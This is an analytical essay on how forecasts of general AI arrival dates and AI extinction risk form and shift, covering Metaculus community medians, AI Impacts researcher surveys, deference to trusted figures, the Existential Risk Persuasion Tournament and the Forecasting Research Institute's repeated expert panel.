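For the weakly general version, the median in mid-2026 was September 2027, with a middle half from 23 September 2026 to November 2029 and about 1,800 forecasters. Three years earlier, the median had been 2026, the year in The Decoder's headline. Over those three years, the date for the weaker version moved about a year later, while the date for full general AI moved slightly earlier. One plausible reason is that a single system has to meet every criterion, so one neglected test can keep a question open while AI advances quickly elsewhere. Both questions were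 still open in mid-2026, so forecasters had not been scored on either.

### Copying or a common response to news

The fall in the median since 2020 can easily be explained without copying, since everyone saw ChatGPT and its successors. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups, including leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers and two sets of superforecasters, and reports that estimates shortened in every group in recent years. People outside Metaculus weren't looking at its median as they answered, though some had surely read it, since its dates are widely quoted.

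The median should respond to news more gradually if forecasters copy it. Suppose the displayed median is 2033 and a new AI system moves everyone's private estimate to 2028. If people ignore the display, the median falls to 2028 once enough of them have updated. This can take few updates, because on a question with 1,900 forecasters the newest 59 hold half the weight. If each person instead moves halfway from 2028 towards the displayed median, the first wave of updates brings it to 2030.5, the second to about 2029 and the third to about 2028.6. A run of moves in the same direction, with no further news, is a sign of copying.

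The public record of the general-AI question has too few clean episodes for this test. From 2020 to 2023 the median moved consistently earlier, but AI also kept improving. Since late 2024 the median has changed direction twice, which could reflect news, turnover among forecasters, or both. People also tend to revise too cautiously even when they see no one else's forecast, which would produce the same run of small steps as copying.

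Shorter questions offer better comparisons, such as between forecasts made an hour before the community median is revealed and forecasts made an hour after. Both groups of forecasters know the same news, but only the second can see the median. If forecasts are closer together just after the median appears, on average over many questions, the display is the likely cause. Some people may wait to see the median before they forecast, so researchers should also check whether the same kinds of people forecast before and after it appears.

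Automatic withdrawal offers another way to test for copying. When old forecasts lapse on a date fixed in advance, the median can shift even though nothing has happened in the world. If later forecasters follow such a shift, they must be responding to the displayed median. This test could work on a question such as the top score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 before 2027, which had 755 forecasters in mid-2026, but not on the general-AI questions, where forecasts last for many years.

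Both comparisons need individual forecasts and the times they were made. The public data include the history of the median but not each person's forecasts, which is also why the analysis of the 626 questions had to use medians and ranges. Metaculus gave the individual records to Hoga and Lehmann, so other researchers could run these tests if it agreed to share them again. They would also need to know which accounts had hidden the median, so they could tell who saw it.

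The forecasts for full general AI made while the median was hidden date from 2020, when the median was about 50 years away, so they can't serve as a blind baseline for 2026. Metaculus would need to collect new blind forecasts by hiding the median from randomly chosen visitors, as Estimize did in 2015. If the logarithms of the predicted waiting times roughly follow a bell curve, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect whether showing the median narrows the spread of dates by a quarter. Detecting a narrowing of a tenth would take about 700 in each group, and the question took six years to attract 1,900 people.

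## Surveys of AI researchers: no consensus on the form, but much of it in the air

Forecasters on Metaculus can see the community prediction every time they return to a question. Researchers who fill in a one-off survey can't see one another's answers, but many have heard colleagues' forecasts or read about an earlier survey. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for their forecasts.

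### Who answered and what they saw

In the main question, respondents say when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, answer a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

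The table combines figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and its 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). Each date is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance, every task | Even chance, every occupation |
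|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, wrote in October 2025 that the 2024 results were still to come. The December 2024 survey that Todd quotes, which gave a date of about 2054 for solving a Millennium Prize problem, may be the one she meant.

Respondents answered alone, through a private link, and the published questions contain no earlier results. But the invitations linked to previous surveys, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2022 email linked to the Google Scholar page for the 2016 paper. The 2023 email linked to the web page on the 2022 survey and to the 2016 paper's abstract, which is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. Anyone who clicked could read earlier dates minutes before giving their own. Others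 would have known them already, since the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017 and many researchers had taken part before.

One comparison suggests that this exposure did not matter much. AI Impacts had invited only authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences until 2023, when it added four more publication venues. Respondents who had published only at the new venues gave a date for high-level machine intelligence within about three months of everyone else's. If previous contact with the survey strongly affected answers, the gap should have been larger. But the test is weak, because only some of the NeurIPS and ICML authors had taken part before and press coverage reached both groups.

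### What blind answers did and did not buy

Because respondents couldn't see a consensus, the survey recorded how widely their answers differed. A few answered "never", which the researchers coded as 100 million years. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". Either respondents considered differences of decades small, or they didn't know how widely their colleagues disagreed.

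Blind answers also made it easier to see opinion change. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If respondents in 2023 had seen the previous date of 2060 and moved halfway towards it from their own estimates, the new date would have been 2053 or 2054, and the survey would have shown only half the change.

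But asking people separately did not remove errors they shared, such as giving too late a date for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected that in 2050, and expected AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2045.

The private form also didn't ensure that people had a considered view to report. The researchers estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. People who know a lot may also have been harder to reach. Researchers in industry, who are the most likely to know about unreleased systems, were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who didn't respond. Hiding the median could not add any private information held by people who didn't respond.

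### How much the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks about timelines in two ways. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both methods ask for points on the same probability curve, so two random halves of a large group should give similar dates. In 2023, the date at which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible was 2040 for people who gave years and 2057 for people who gave probabilities.

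We can see how different those views are by assuming that the machines, if they have not yet arrived, have the same chance of arriving each year. If there is an even chance of arrival within m years, the probability of arrival within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m).

| Time from the survey | Probability if m = 17 | Probability if m = 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33% | 18% |
| 20 years | 56% | 33% |
| 40 years | 80% | 56% |

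A planner looking 20 years ahead would therefore get "more likely than not" from one half of the researchers and "one in three" from the other. AI Impacts gives the two halves equal weight and averages their curves. With x = 2^(−t/34), the average of the two curves in the table reaches 50% when x² + x = 1, so x = 0.618 and t = 23.6 years, which gives the published date of 2047. The most widely quoted date in the survey is thus an average of two quite different answers. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which way of asking is more accurate.

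The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, although machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon, and name a job that machines would take over last, which may have made automation seem more difficult. Some respondents may also have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

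The researchers also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in their own field since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, or 2042, which was earlier than the date from either of the other two questions.

These effects can be compared with the effect of showing a median. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project seem to have moved about a tenth of the way to the crowd's view, and Estimize users moved a little over halfway. If the 2023 form had shown the previous survey's median of 2060 to the half of the sample whose even-chance date was 2040, shifts of those sizes would have moved that date to about 2042 or a little past 2050.

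| Change to the survey | Shift in the date |
|---|---|
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | 69 years later |
| Asking for probabilities instead of years | 17 years later |
| Showing 2060, if people move halfway | 10 years later |
| Showing 2060, if people move a tenth of the way | 2 years later |

Showing respondents an outdated median, even one that was 20 years off, would probably have moved the date less than the choice between two reasonable forms of the question. Showing them the median of their own group's current answers would hardly have moved it.

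A display could still do harm. AI Impacts keeps its wording almost constant, so wording effects largely cancel out when readers compare one year with another. A displayed median would pull each new survey towards the last one, distorting the year-to-year comparisons that the series is best suited to make. It would also narrow the spread of answers. But a display might reveal inconsistencies. People about to answer 2116 for automating every occupation might reconsider if they saw that their colleagues had said 2047 for every task.

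### Whom people defer to

A researcher who has barely thought about AI timelines still has to give an answer, and is likely to draw on dates they have heard elsewhere. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that most people who state a date have not formed their own view, and that everyone treats everyone else's date as an independent judgement when nearly all of them come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that people would become overconfident by counting each repetition of the same view as new evidence, and that groups of friends could settle on similar dates for no good reason.

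In a comment on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer says that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He traced the claim back through several of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. A survey of those people would have counted one person's opinion a dozen times. But AI did reach the threshold about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis had given them all an accurate forecast.

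The damage to a survey depends on how unequally people defer. Suppose everyone in a survey repeats someone else's date, 40% of them from one person and 10% from each of six others. If the seven people's errors are independent and typically ten years, the survey's mean is typically wrong by

10 × √(0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 4.7 years

That is about as accurate as the mean of four or five independent forecasters, whether the survey has a hundred respondents or ten thousand.

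Clarke recommends that people who haven't formed their own view say whom they are following, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask where it came from. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports his October 2022 survey of whom people defer to, which he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk. The 91 respondents named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves.

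The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose forecasts used the computing power of the human brain as a benchmark. Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices did not change the overall pattern. The analysis grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions.

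These results partly support Clarke's suspicion. A handful of names accounted for much of the deference, but many respondents also said they relied on their own judgement. The share who said so may be too high. One reader pointed out that it is flattering to claim a view of one's own, and that some of the less popular names on the list probably deferred to the popular ones. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey didn't measure how much weight they gave to each person. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how carefully they must check someone else's argument before counting it as their own view. Emrik, a forum user, warned in reply to Clarke that people can believe they are weighing technical reasons when they are trusting the person who gave them.

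### The possible loop

These habits could combine with published surveys to form a loop:

1. Researchers publish a median date, and news reports and forum posts repeat it.
2. Some readers adopt the date or move towards it.
3. A later survey asks some of those readers for their forecasts.
4. The new median comes out close to the old one, and its publishers present it as fresh evidence.
5. Readers become more confident because two surveys agree.

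This can happen even when the form shows no median. The loop can repeat a good date as easily as a wrong one. Its main effect is false confidence, but it can also slow the response to news, as copying a displayed median would.

The early AI Impacts surveys look consistent with such a loop. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from late 2019, which used a slightly different definition and also got 2060. The first survey had received worldwide attention before the other two, which nearly matched it. But the results would also have matched if researchers had seen no reason to change their minds.

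Other evidence points against a strong loop. Before any of these surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from a survey of experts, yet the 2016 respondents gave a later date. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their date as a group had moved from 2062 to 2076. If the published date of 2061 had drawn them toward it, their date should have stayed about the same. The panel was small and the change was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence. The 13-year drop in 2023 is stronger evidence. The published date of 2060 evidently did not stop researchers from giving earlier dates when they saw large advances in AI, though it may have made the drop smaller.

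Researchers' answers also differ by region. In 2023, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, and Asian respondents had also given earlier dates than North American ones in 2016 and 2022. If everyone had read the same date, this gap should have been smaller. Readers of the forum survey noticed that few respondents deferred to Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys. Dates seem to have spread in that community mainly through a few trusted people, and less through published medians.

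### Different communities, different dates

More recent surveys show large differences between groups. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the conference authors' date of 2047, although the two surveys used almost the same definition and were only about a year apart.

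*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 survey of people attending a meeting on existential risk, found that 59 respondents gave a median of 2033 for an even chance of artificial general intelligence. One reader estimated from the charts that the middle half of their dates ran from about 2032 to 2037. The same reader put the middle half of the conference authors' dates in 2023 at about 2045 to some year after 2120. Metaculus's median for general AI was November 2030 in mid-2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a narrower question from the spring 2026 wave of a repeated panel, about when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

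If one published median dominated everyone's thinking, these groups should have given similar dates. The narrow range among the safety leaders could still come from deference within their own community, or from selection, as another reader of that survey argued. People who think general AI is far away are less likely to make AI safety their career, and people who worry about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting. Differences in definitions and timing also explain part of the gap between the safety leaders and the conference authors, who answered more than two years earlier.

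A survey could help separate selection from deference by asking respondents what date they would have given before they joined the field. If safety leaders already expected early dates when they joined, selection is the better explanation. If their dates later moved towards their colleagues' dates without much news in between, deference is more likely. People remember their old opinions badly, so forecasts they wrote down at the time would be better evidence.

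Agreement inside a community can also reflect good information. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Digest respondents' median forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks, too low on AI revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. A group that merely echoed an unfounded belief in rapid progress would probably have overestimated the benchmark scores. These results don't show whether the same people are right about 2030.

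### When deferring is right

Deferring to others can be the right choice for someone with a decision to make. A student choosing between a six-year degree and a job in AI safety might expect human-level AI in about 2045 from their own reading, while the people whose judgement they trust most expect it in about 2033. If those people know more than the student does, their forecasts are good evidence, and the student should plan for a date closer to 2033 rather than keep to 2045 just to remain independent.

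If the student then writes 2035 on a survey form, the answer is honest but adds little to the survey, like a forecast moved towards a displayed median. The date the student would give without deferring is more useful to the survey, even though the student should use the date after deferring for their own plans. Deferring also works only if other people keep working out their own views, because otherwise there would be no better-informed judgement to follow.

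Some people keep two dates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. In an online discussion of AI timelines, one participant put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, and deliberately kept this figure close to their own view to avoid deference cascades. Taking other people's views into account would have made the range slightly wider and the median later. A survey could ask for both dates and publish both medians, and the gap between them would show how much of the consensus came from deference.

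However, the two dates are hard to separate. Emrik notes that they "bleed into each other over time", and respondents who have read forecasts for years may no longer know what they would have thought without them. Asking for an independent date would therefore remove only the deference they are aware of.

Another reader of Clarke's post, Aaron Mai, proposed an experiment to measure how people defer. Each person would state a probability for some claim about AI, see someone else's probability, and then state a new one. Mai's benchmark for the new probability is the person's own odds multiplied by the other person's. Someone at 60% (odds of 1.5) who sees another person's 70% (odds of 2.33) should move to odds of 3.5, or 78%, which is higher than either started with. The rule is right only if the two people started from even odds and have separate evidence. If both got their figures from the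 same report, 78% is too high.

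## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what happened to AI forecasts after months of exchange

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, and paid them to be accurate and to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks. The exchange was far larger and looser than Mai's experiment, which would measure how one person's forecast shifts after seeing one other forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

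Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These figures are probably swapped, because the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters as answering the question about extinction from AI. About 30 AI specialists, whom the institute calls domain experts, also answered it, though they did not necessarily build AI systems. One superforecaster, in a LessWrong post titled *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes taking part and meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

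### What people saw and what they earned

The tournament had four stages, and everyone began by forecasting alone. Participants then joined teams, where they could see teammates' forecasts, read and discuss the reasons for them, and revise their own. Towards the end, each team wrote a wiki summarising its members' arguments and read other teams' wikis. As in a classical Delphi study, participants answered privately first and saw reasons along with the feedback, but here they could also reply to one another directly.

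Participants made their first forecasts without seeing one another's, but they could already consult outside forecasts. The team summaries that Hadshar quotes cite Metaculus, the AI Impacts surveys and Ajeya Cotra's work, and one includes the argument that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for longer.

The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Questions about events up to 2030 used an ordinary scoring rule. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be scored in time to pay participants, so for later dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Each person gave their own forecast and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The institute also offered prizes for good written reasoning.

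Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out the theory in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers randomly divide strong forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If the teams cannot communicate, the evidence is usually the best guide to the other team's median, so trying to predict it should lead people to look for the true answer. The method works only if the organisers make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive.

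But reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. A forecaster who finds an argument that raises their estimate of the risk from 1% to 3%, but expects the other group to miss it, would expect to earn the most by predicting 1%. The superforecaster on LessWrong thought the rule encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from relying on evidence that is hard to explain, though the rewards may have been too small to matter much. Asking separately for people's own forecasts reduces this problem, because they can still record 3% there.

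Participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI domain experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, but it was 0.24% for the five with the highest scores. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

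### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows the medians when forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Extinction means that AI reduces the human population to below 5,000. "Advanced AI" is a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a hard Atari game. Forecasters also predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

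| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |

The ranges in brackets run from the typical person's 5th percentile to their 95th, so they show how unsure individuals were, not how much they disagreed. Each group's range easily includes the other group's median date. Only nine domain experts gave a date, and only five answered the questions about Bostrom.

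The institute had expected discussion to bring forecasts together. According to Morris, who wrote about the tournament's lessons with the institute, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, such as extinction from AI by 2100. According to the LessWrong account, domain experts and superforecasters did converge somewhat on AI risk, even though the superforecasters became more sceptical and so moved away from the experts. The experts must therefore have moved further in the same direction.

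Some people did change their minds a lot. The superforecaster raised the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 from 0.01% to 2% after another participant suggested an alien invasion and the organisers confirmed that it would count. The superforecasters' median on that question still ended at 0.0043%. An expert who commented on the post recalls persuading quite a few people to raise their risk estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but saw little change overall.

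Forecasts of computing costs for the largest AI experiment converged more than forecasts on most other AI questions. The domain experts' median forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million. The experts herded towards the superforecasters' lower figures, which may have made their own forecast worse. Hadshar compares the tournament's answers with figures from Epoch AI, which put the largest training run in 2023 at about $60 million and growth in spending at 34% to 91% a year. At those rates, the largest run in 2030 would cost between about $470 million and $5.6 billion. If the experts were forecasting for 2030, they started too high and ended too low, and their final forecast was further from the middle of that range on a ratio scale than their first. But few AI specialists answered this question, so one or two people leaving could also have moved the median a long way.

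The form of the question seems to have mattered at least as much as the discussion. In an unpaid survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although the smaller number who answered the Bostrom question had given about 21% for 2050. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, which is probably a harder test than Bostrom's opinion. The effect was much larger in a separate survey of the public, where estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

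### Whether teams converged without the two groups converging

The gap between experts and superforecasters stayed nearly as large as it had been at the start, which implies that people on mixed teams gave little weight to their team's average. If everyone on a mixed team moves a tenth of the way towards the team's average, the gap between the two groups shrinks by a tenth, whatever the proportion of experts to superforecasters. If everyone moves halfway, as Estimize users roughly did, the gap halves.

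People could still have herded towards teammates who already agreed with them. Suppose two experts start at 1% and 9%, and two superforecasters at 0.1% and 0.9%. After weeks of discussion, the experts are at 4% and 6%, and the superforecasters at 0.4% and 0.6%. The group medians are still 5% and 0.5%, but each group's spread has shrunk by three-quarters. A reader who saw only the medians would miss that the forecasters had influenced each other.

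Each group's median pools people from all the teams, so it can't be used to tell whether teammates' forecasts became more alike. Comparing teams would be a better test. If people were assigned to teams at random, teammates' first forecasts should be no more alike than those of people on different teams. If their last forecasts are more alike, the exchange probably caused it. The size of this effect would measure how much independence the teams lost, even where the two groups still disagreed.

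The groups may have moved so little toward each other because participants hardly engaged with one another. Several participants describe the exchange this way in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One, who remembers the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, waited more than a week for most replies and had forgotten the details by then. According to the LessWrong account, discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks but continued for nearly three months, spread over 59 questions. The interface was so complicated that people often entered forecasts in the wrong order, which hid them from others.

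The institute tested this explanation in a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Karger describes it in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *#200 – Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments, but their views converged very little. The institute had chosen them because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

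The follow-up also looked for short-term events that would settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* estimates that one of the best such questions would close about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Karger concludes that the groups differed mainly over long-run expectations and general views of how the world works.

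A similar pattern appears in the survey after the tournament. Superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and domain experts had put it at 2%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised these estimates to 1% and 6%. Agreeing on a timeline would have left the experts' estimate six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The failure to converge on extinction risk is therefore weaker evidence about surveys of AI dates than it looks, since people may hold on to a general outlook more firmly than to a year.

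### Which forecasts were right

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four concerned AI's performance on tests: the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the MMLU benchmark of general knowledge, the QuALITY benchmark of reading long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

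| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the experts had moved halfway towards the superforecasters on these questions, the average probability they gave the actual outcomes would have fallen to about 17%. On climate technology, the superforecasters were less wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

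Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The two main groups both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individuals in both failed to beat mechanical rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

The median of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. Because the first result compares a crowd with its members, it doesn't show that pooling experts and superforecasters beat either group's own median. A pooled median normally lies between the two group medians, so the experts' median should have been more accurate than the pooled one on the AI tests, and the superforecasters'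 median should have been more accurate on hydrogen.

The assessment compares groups of people, not stages of the tournament, so it doesn't show whether months of exchange made anyone more accurate. The institute could score the first private forecasts on the same 38 questions. But as with a Delphi panel, it would also need people who had revised alone, to separate the effect of exchange from the effect of revising.

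Accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk, so it doesn't show which group to trust about 2100. It is relevant to the dates for advanced AI, though, because all the errors on AI tests were underestimates of progress. By mid-2026, the Metaculus median for full general AI was November 2030, about 16 years before the experts' date in the tournament and 30 years before the superforecasters'. The Metaculus definition is harder to meet in one respect because it also requires robotic skills. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and that forecast will be scored with the tournament's other 2030 questions.

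The participants stopped revising a month before ChatGPT came out. Since then, estimated timelines have shortened in every group that 80,000 Hours reviewed, so new AI systems seem to have changed forecasts more than four months of argument did. The institute's later panel repeats its surveys, so it is better suited to tracking such changes.

### Who stayed, and what a randomised version would need

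According to a reader of the institute's announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Dropout on this scale can create the appearance of convergence or hide real convergence. Suppose six experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 10%, so their median is 4%. If the three with the highest estimates leave, the median falls to 2% although nobody has changed their mind. If the three with the lowest estimates leave, it rises to 8%. Medians from the first and last stages are therefore comparable only if the same people are in both.

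Dropout also changed the mix of people the remaining participants heard from. According to the LessWrong account, superforecasters generally made up more than 55% of those answering a given question, which may have put mild pressure on the experts to lower their forecasts.

The experts had not joined at random either. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where people often discuss risks from AI, so the experts' forecasts could have been correlated before the tournament began. Another commenter suggests that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing than their colleagues to believe in large risks.

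Many of the participants who stayed put in less effort over time. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and lost motivation as everything took longer than expected. Someone who stops reading other people's arguments will keep the same forecast, which will look like firm disagreement in the records.

A randomised version of the tournament would collect everyone's private forecasts, then assign each team by chance to revise alone, see teammates' numbers, read teammates' reasons without numbers, or see both. The analysis would have to treat each team as a single unit, because teammates influence one another. With a dozen people per team, the tournament's 169 participants would make only 14 teams. Comparing seven teams with seven others would reliably detect only very large differences between team averages, of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, so the study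 would need several times as many people.

The organisers would also need to keep the last forecasts of anyone who dropped out and pay people enough to finish. A short list of questions would help maintain effort. Some of the questions should resolve within a year or two, so that researchers could score each team's median as well as its members' forecasts.

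## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: repeated surveys and forecasts of the panel's own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), replaced one long discussion with short surveys that the same people answer about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave were 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years.

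Each wave has five or six questions, and panellists write a reason for each forecast. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, nearly three times as long as AI researchers spent on the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

### What panellists see before they answer

According to Murphy and colleagues, panellists see the question, detailed rules for how the institute will resolve it, some background and, where possible, a historical baseline. They can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results. Panellists therefore appear to answer without seeing other forecasts from the same wave, though they may have seen those from earlier waves.

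The institute first released results on 10 November 2025, after the first three waves had closed and ten days before the fourth opened. Since that release, panellists have been able to look up earlier forecasts on the project's website. Superforecasters may also have seen them elsewhere, since Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, discussed the fifth wave in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Only the first three waves closed before anyone could read the panel's earlier answers.

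An error in the displayed baseline can also mislead the whole panel at once. When panellists forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist, they saw a current figure of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the displayed baseline but only 4.4 times the corrected one. If they had seen the corrected figure, experts who reached 18% by multiplying the current level would have answered about 37%, while those with a fixed level in mind would still have said 18%. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that most forecasters expected about 4% for the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The low baseline may have contributed to this underestimate, though panellists also underestimated AI on questions whose baselines were correct.

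### The question the panel answered twice

In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They spread their probabilities over a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. Someone who gives half their probability to level 7 and half to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The table shows the average expected level reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

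| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The table covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. About a quarter therefore made large changes, but these mostly offset each other.

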